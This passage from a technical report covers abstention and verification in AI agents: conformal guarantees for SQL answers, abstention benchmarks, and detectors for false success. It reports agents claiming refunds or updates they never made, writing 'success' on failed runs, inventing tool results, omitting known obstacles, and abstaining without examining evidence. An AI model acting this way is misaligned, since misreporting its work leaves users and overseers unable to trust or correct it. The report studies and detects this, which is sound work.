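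The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and only if new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. The particular threshold the company chooses could perform worse.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a system must decline to limit errors among the answers it gives. If a share μ of all its answers would be wrong and the target is a lower share α, it must decline at least:

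(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a system gets 20% of questions wrong, it must decline at least 15.8% of them to bring the error rate among its answers down to 5%. Out of 1,000 questions, a system with a perfect confidence score would decline 158, all of which it would have gotten wrong. The other 842 would include 42 errors, or 5%. With a real confidence score, the system also declines some questions it would have gotten right, so it has to decline more in total.

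Kotte also found that thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed the target on another in 14 of 16 cases. A company that calibrates on questions from its sales staff therefore can't assume the same error rate when its accountants start using the system.

Conformal methods can also work before the query is finished. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) uses one to detect where the model may go wrong while it is choosing tables and columns.

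### Which answers count as wrong

The calibration set needs labels showing which answers are correct. Researchers usually create these automatically by running the model's SQL and a reference query on a database and comparing the results. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result. For example, one query might return the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog, while another returns first names shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. Their results differ only if two students have the same first name.

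*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these labels matter. An oracle is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. The researchers gave four models 508 questions, sampled 50 queries per question and grouped the queries by their results. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence score. The researchers set a confidence threshold for a 10% error rate, using labels from the single database supplied with the benchmark.

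Checking the same answers on dozens of databases for each set of tables raised the measured error rate by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points. Two SQL experts also judged the answers of two models without seeing the reference queries or the automatic labels.

| Model | Single database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

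These rates also count errors as a share of all questions, so by the experts' judgment the real error rate was about double the promised 10%. The stricter automatic test didn't reliably fix this, since its error rate was too low for XiYan-32B and too high for Kwai-32B. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers the test accepted were wrong, but that only about 37% of those it rejected were.

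Faulty reference queries explain some of the disagreement. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the query returns nothing. A model that finds the number is then marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query, though the experts who checked these queries were from their own laboratory.

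The expert error rates cover only two models and one family of test questions, so they don't show how far off other systems would be. But they show that a conformal guarantee can be calculated correctly and still be wrong, because the formula assumes the labels are correct. Wu's design doesn't use calibration labels, but it depends on people to write its templates correctly. If someone writes a template with the wrong column, every answer from that template is wrong, and the confirmation won't reveal it.

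### When the price is worth paying

There is little evidence for Wu's design. Wu's report omits accuracy, coverage and adoption figures for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how often the system declined questions. Wu's team also didn't count how often the system answered directly, asked for details or fell back on suggestions, which Wu regrets. Wu knows of no study that has directly tested the central claim that users notice a refusal but not a plausible wrong number.

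The protection also depends on people reading the confirmation. A hurried user who asks why phone sales in Riverton fell may accept the system's rewording, "What are the phone sales in Riverton?", and get a correct answer to a different question. Wu acknowledges that users may agree carelessly. The risk is probably greater if the user is an AI agent, a case Wu also has in mind, because a language model would then be checking the question.

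The Apple team later began replacing the templates with an agent that looks up names and dates and writes its own SQL. Wu considers this consistent with the original idea, because the database still does the arithmetic and the tool calls leave a partial record. But the model that writes the query can change the value by choosing the wrong column or filter, so the new system no longer follows the rule that the model may never influence it. Wu's own comparison lists the new system's typical failure as a "fluent wrong answer".

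Wu thinks the original design is worth its limited coverage when the user can't or won't check the query, the same kinds of questions recur, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. Sales reporting met all three conditions. Wu also works through the design for hospital wards and company finance, but hasn't built either system. An analyst who reads SQL and is exploring an unfamiliar problem meets none of the conditions, and would do better with a model that writes queries for the analyst to inspect.

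If questions are too varied for templates but the other two conditions hold, Wu suggests a hybrid in which templates answer every question they match and a model attempts the rest. The grounder selects the route, so the choice doesn't depend on a confidence score. Wu leaves open how to show users that the two kinds of answer differ in reliability. When the answer goes to another program, the system could add a field that records the route, so that a payment program, for example, could accept only values from a template.

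## Agents that report success after failing

Wu's original assistant can't return a number without running a query, but most agents write their own reports of what they did. If a report has no status field, or its status is false, a later program has to work out whether the result is missing.

### Recognising an abstention in free text

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, asking for the weight or explaining why the weight matters, so searching replies for a list of phrases would miss many abstentions. *AbstentionBench* instead used a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read each question and reply and judge whether the first model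 had abstained.

To test this judge, they labelled 300 replies by hand, using half to adjust the judge and half to measure its accuracy. They also tried two larger judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people | "Yes" verdicts that were right | Abstentions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

The larger judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B, which the benchmark uses, missed about one abstention in six.

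A receiving program would probably get worse results from the same judge. The judge's prompt includes a label showing whether the model should have abstained, and a program handling a new question has no such label. The judge also counts some replies that contain answers as abstentions, such as a reply to an ambiguous question that answers each possible meaning. A program that discarded every reply marked "Yes" would lose those answers.

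Models also decline to answer by denying the question's premise. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), such denials made up 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions when the models had no retrieved documents. The questions are called unanswerable because their answers appear in documents published after a cut-off date, so some of the denials are probably false. A program that counts all denials as abstentions would record the false ones as honest "I don't know" answers.

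### Reasoning models and the newest results

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training models to reason at length reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When they let one of the models, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of problems and fell on another.

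The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* and Li and Gu report the same pattern in other reasoning models. A program could search the reasoning for these doubts, but Kirichenko and colleagues' judge raised more false alarms when it was given the reasoning. Rewards for correct answers probably contribute to the problem, since abstention also fell in Tülu 3, another family of models, after training with such rewards.

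*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan robots' actions and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better on unanswerable questions, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain could compete with much larger ones.

Several of the newest models have a different problem. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked agents about land changes over four decades of satellite images. Twelve of the questions had too little evidence for an answer, and each model attempted each one three times. The table compares these runs with runs on answerable "recognition" questions.

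| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions | Share of those abstentions made without viewing an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 runs | 40.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% | – |

GPT-6 Astra recognised every case of insufficient evidence, but it also abstained on more than a third of the recognition runs. When it abstained on those runs, it had typically made only two tool calls and usually hadn't looked at the images. An agent doesn't need to abstain this often to recognise missing evidence, since Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well on the twelve questions that lacked sufficient evidence and rarely abstained on the others.

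*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with a wrong one. This raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct option was present and 74.1% when it was absent. If half the questions lacked a correct option, only 54% of its abstentions would be on those questions. Some abstentions on the other questions may still be honest, because a model that doesn't know the answer may not recognise it in a list.

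### Claims of success with nothing behind them

A receiving program can at least detect an abstention. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what the paper calls false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

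The study's main data come from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which software compares the final database with the expected one. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' final messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. In a check of 200 messages, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones.

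Agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may be why the agents made fewer false claims. However, telecom was the only domain with this feature and had just 15 false reports of success, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference. The share also varied among models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, rather than check the database.

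A status field didn't solve the problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Coding agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, and automatic tests then check the apps. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so their status couldn't be used to tell whether a task had succeeded. The other two sometimes did, but Advani found that they had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs where they wrote a status.

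That percentage covers only failed runs. Advani's counts also imply how often each status was right.

| Status written by the agent | Task succeeded | Task failed | Status was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "success" | 589 | 1,425 | 29% |
| "fail" | 0 | 454 | 100% |

Every "fail" status was correct, but fewer than a third of the "success" statuses were. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, that failed most of these tasks. A more capable agent's "success" statuses would be correct more often simply because the agent would fail less.

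### Why language models make poor judges of success

Developers often have a second model read an agent's run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well this works. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

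Advani tried five judges and several prompts on tau2-bench, and the best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. Sonnet scored only 0.632 when given the expected actions and the scoring criteria. On AppWorld, where the judges saw a list of API calls and had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54. Sonnet scored as low as 0.27 there, which means it usually ranked the two in the wrong order.

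Confident wording seems to mislead the judges. On tau2-bench, they rated failed tasks as more complete when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The wording of the final message can't be the only cause, because removing that message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. The AppWorld runs had no final messages, and Advani thinks the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of success. All five judges are older models, so current models may do better.

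### Detectors that count words

Advani's much simpler alternative counts the words and two-word phrases in each run, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs (a weighting called TF-IDF), and trains a small classifier on labelled examples. On tasks absent from the training data, such detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the "words" are API calls. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. One of the detectors takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

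The 0.95 is less useful than it looks because the AppWorld data contained only failed runs. The detector learned to separate false successes from failures the agent reported, which a program could do perfectly by reading the status field Advani used to label the runs. The useful task is to separate false successes from real ones, and the AppWorld experiment didn't test this.

Advani selected the false successes in the tau2-bench experiment by their wording, so the detector might have learned only the phrases used to select them. Removing its 30 most useful words and phrases lowered its score by just 0.001, and a version that ignored the final message still scored 0.92. These results make that explanation less likely, although the first check let the same tasks appear in training and testing.

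The detectors may still fail in a new setting, because they learn words specific to one kind of work. A detector trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored at most 0.70 on average. Adding 100 examples of each class from the new setting raised the score to 0.83. A company would therefore have to find 100 of its own false successes before it could build a good detector, and it would need a reliable way to check outcomes to find them.

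As with flags for missing answers, most of a detector's flags can be wrong when false successes are rare. If 500 of 10,000 runs are false successes, a detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other runs will produce 400 correct flags and 950 wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other runs | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
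| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are right, or 30%. That accuracy may be good enough if people review the flagged runs, since they would find 80% of the false successes by reading 13.5% of the runs. It is too low for a program that automatically repeats every flagged refund, because the program would pay many customers twice.

The base rate also affects one of Advani's comparisons. When each method flags 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But 50% of the detector's flags are right, so it correctly flags 5% of its runs. If those runs are 72% of the false successes, about 7% of all its runs are false successes. The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge, whose flags are right 58% of the time.

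The two methods therefore seem to have been tested on very different mixtures of runs, and comparing 72% with 13% greatly exaggerates the difference between them. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in its mixture could find only about 22% of the false successes. The detector still did better, since its flags were right about seven times as often as random flags would be, compared with 1.3 times for the judge.

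### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also mislead without making a false claim. Suppose a user asks for the total of twelve monthly sales files and the agent finds only eleven. It could report the correct total of those eleven and not mention the missing file.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, according to OpenAI's summary, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

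The summary describes the omitted obstacles as "known", so the problem was in the reporting. That may be why instructions help, as Sethi and colleagues' `retrieval_status` line did. A detector for confident or evasive wording might miss the omission in the sales report, because every sentence could be true. But the failed attempt to open the twelfth file would normally leave an error in the log. Ordinary software could list such errors beside the agent's report, leaving out those the agent later fixed by retrying.

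### Checking the report against other records

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, checked 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Where the full log survived, ordinary code asked four questions about each run it could verify:

1. Did the agent run the tools that the request required?
2. Did those tools receive the right inputs?
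3. If the request called for a change, such as a new appointment, did the final state contain exactly that change?
4. Did the values in the answer match the results of the correct tool calls?

A log of tool calls is enough to check whether an agent ran a tool before reporting a result. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs. This happened largely because, when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the software around it accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. Developers could prevent much of this by stopping the model after each request and returning the tool's real result.

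The second question matters because a successful call can still be the wrong one. After the model wrote an agent's first call, Gurram changed one input, for example from London to Manchester. The log then shows a successful weather lookup for the wrong city. These changes raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models put the increase at only 2.5 percentage points, because it compared answers with descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't include the correct temperature.

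People made similar mistakes when they had the same descriptions. Three annotators agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the code's on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram recomputed what the tools should have returned, and the results supported the code in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18 runs, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, it had correctly declined a request, such as cancelling an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked it wrong because the description assumed that the event existed.

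Gurram's method depends on correct results that are known in advance or can be recomputed, and these are rarely available in a live service. The reference records can also be wrong. In 360 of 945 tasks, the stored list of expected calls contradicted the request, so Gurram had to derive the correct calls from the request. A simpler monitor, designed to run alongside the agent, reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining and did no better than one that abstained at random.

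A log is also good evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Signed receipts, which Gurram mentions as a way to detect invented tool use, address this. The software that runs a tool can record the tool's name, inputs and result, then compute a signature from them with a secret key that the model never sees. Another program later checks the signature, which won't match if anyone has changed even one digit of the result. An agent that never ran the tool has no valid receipt to show. But a receipt proves only what the tool returned, so it can be valid even when the tool returned "#Zx!!" instead of a balance.

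The most direct way to check the $686 refund is to look for it in the airline's database. This check doesn't depend on the agent's wording or log, and a live service can run it without knowing the expected state of the whole database. It is less useful for tasks that only read information, because they leave no new record. False successes made up 94.5% of AppWorld failures on Spotify tasks and 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failures are harder to hide when the task requires an order or a payment.

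An agent can also reach the right final state without following procedure. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of tau2-bench in which 27% to 78% of the runs that were counted as successes broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. To find these cases, an evaluator has to examine the log as well as the database.

A program can use the same log to check a claim that an answer is missing. If GPT-6 Astra reports insufficient evidence about a satellite image and the log shows that it never opened the image, the program can send the task back instead of recording that no answer exists.
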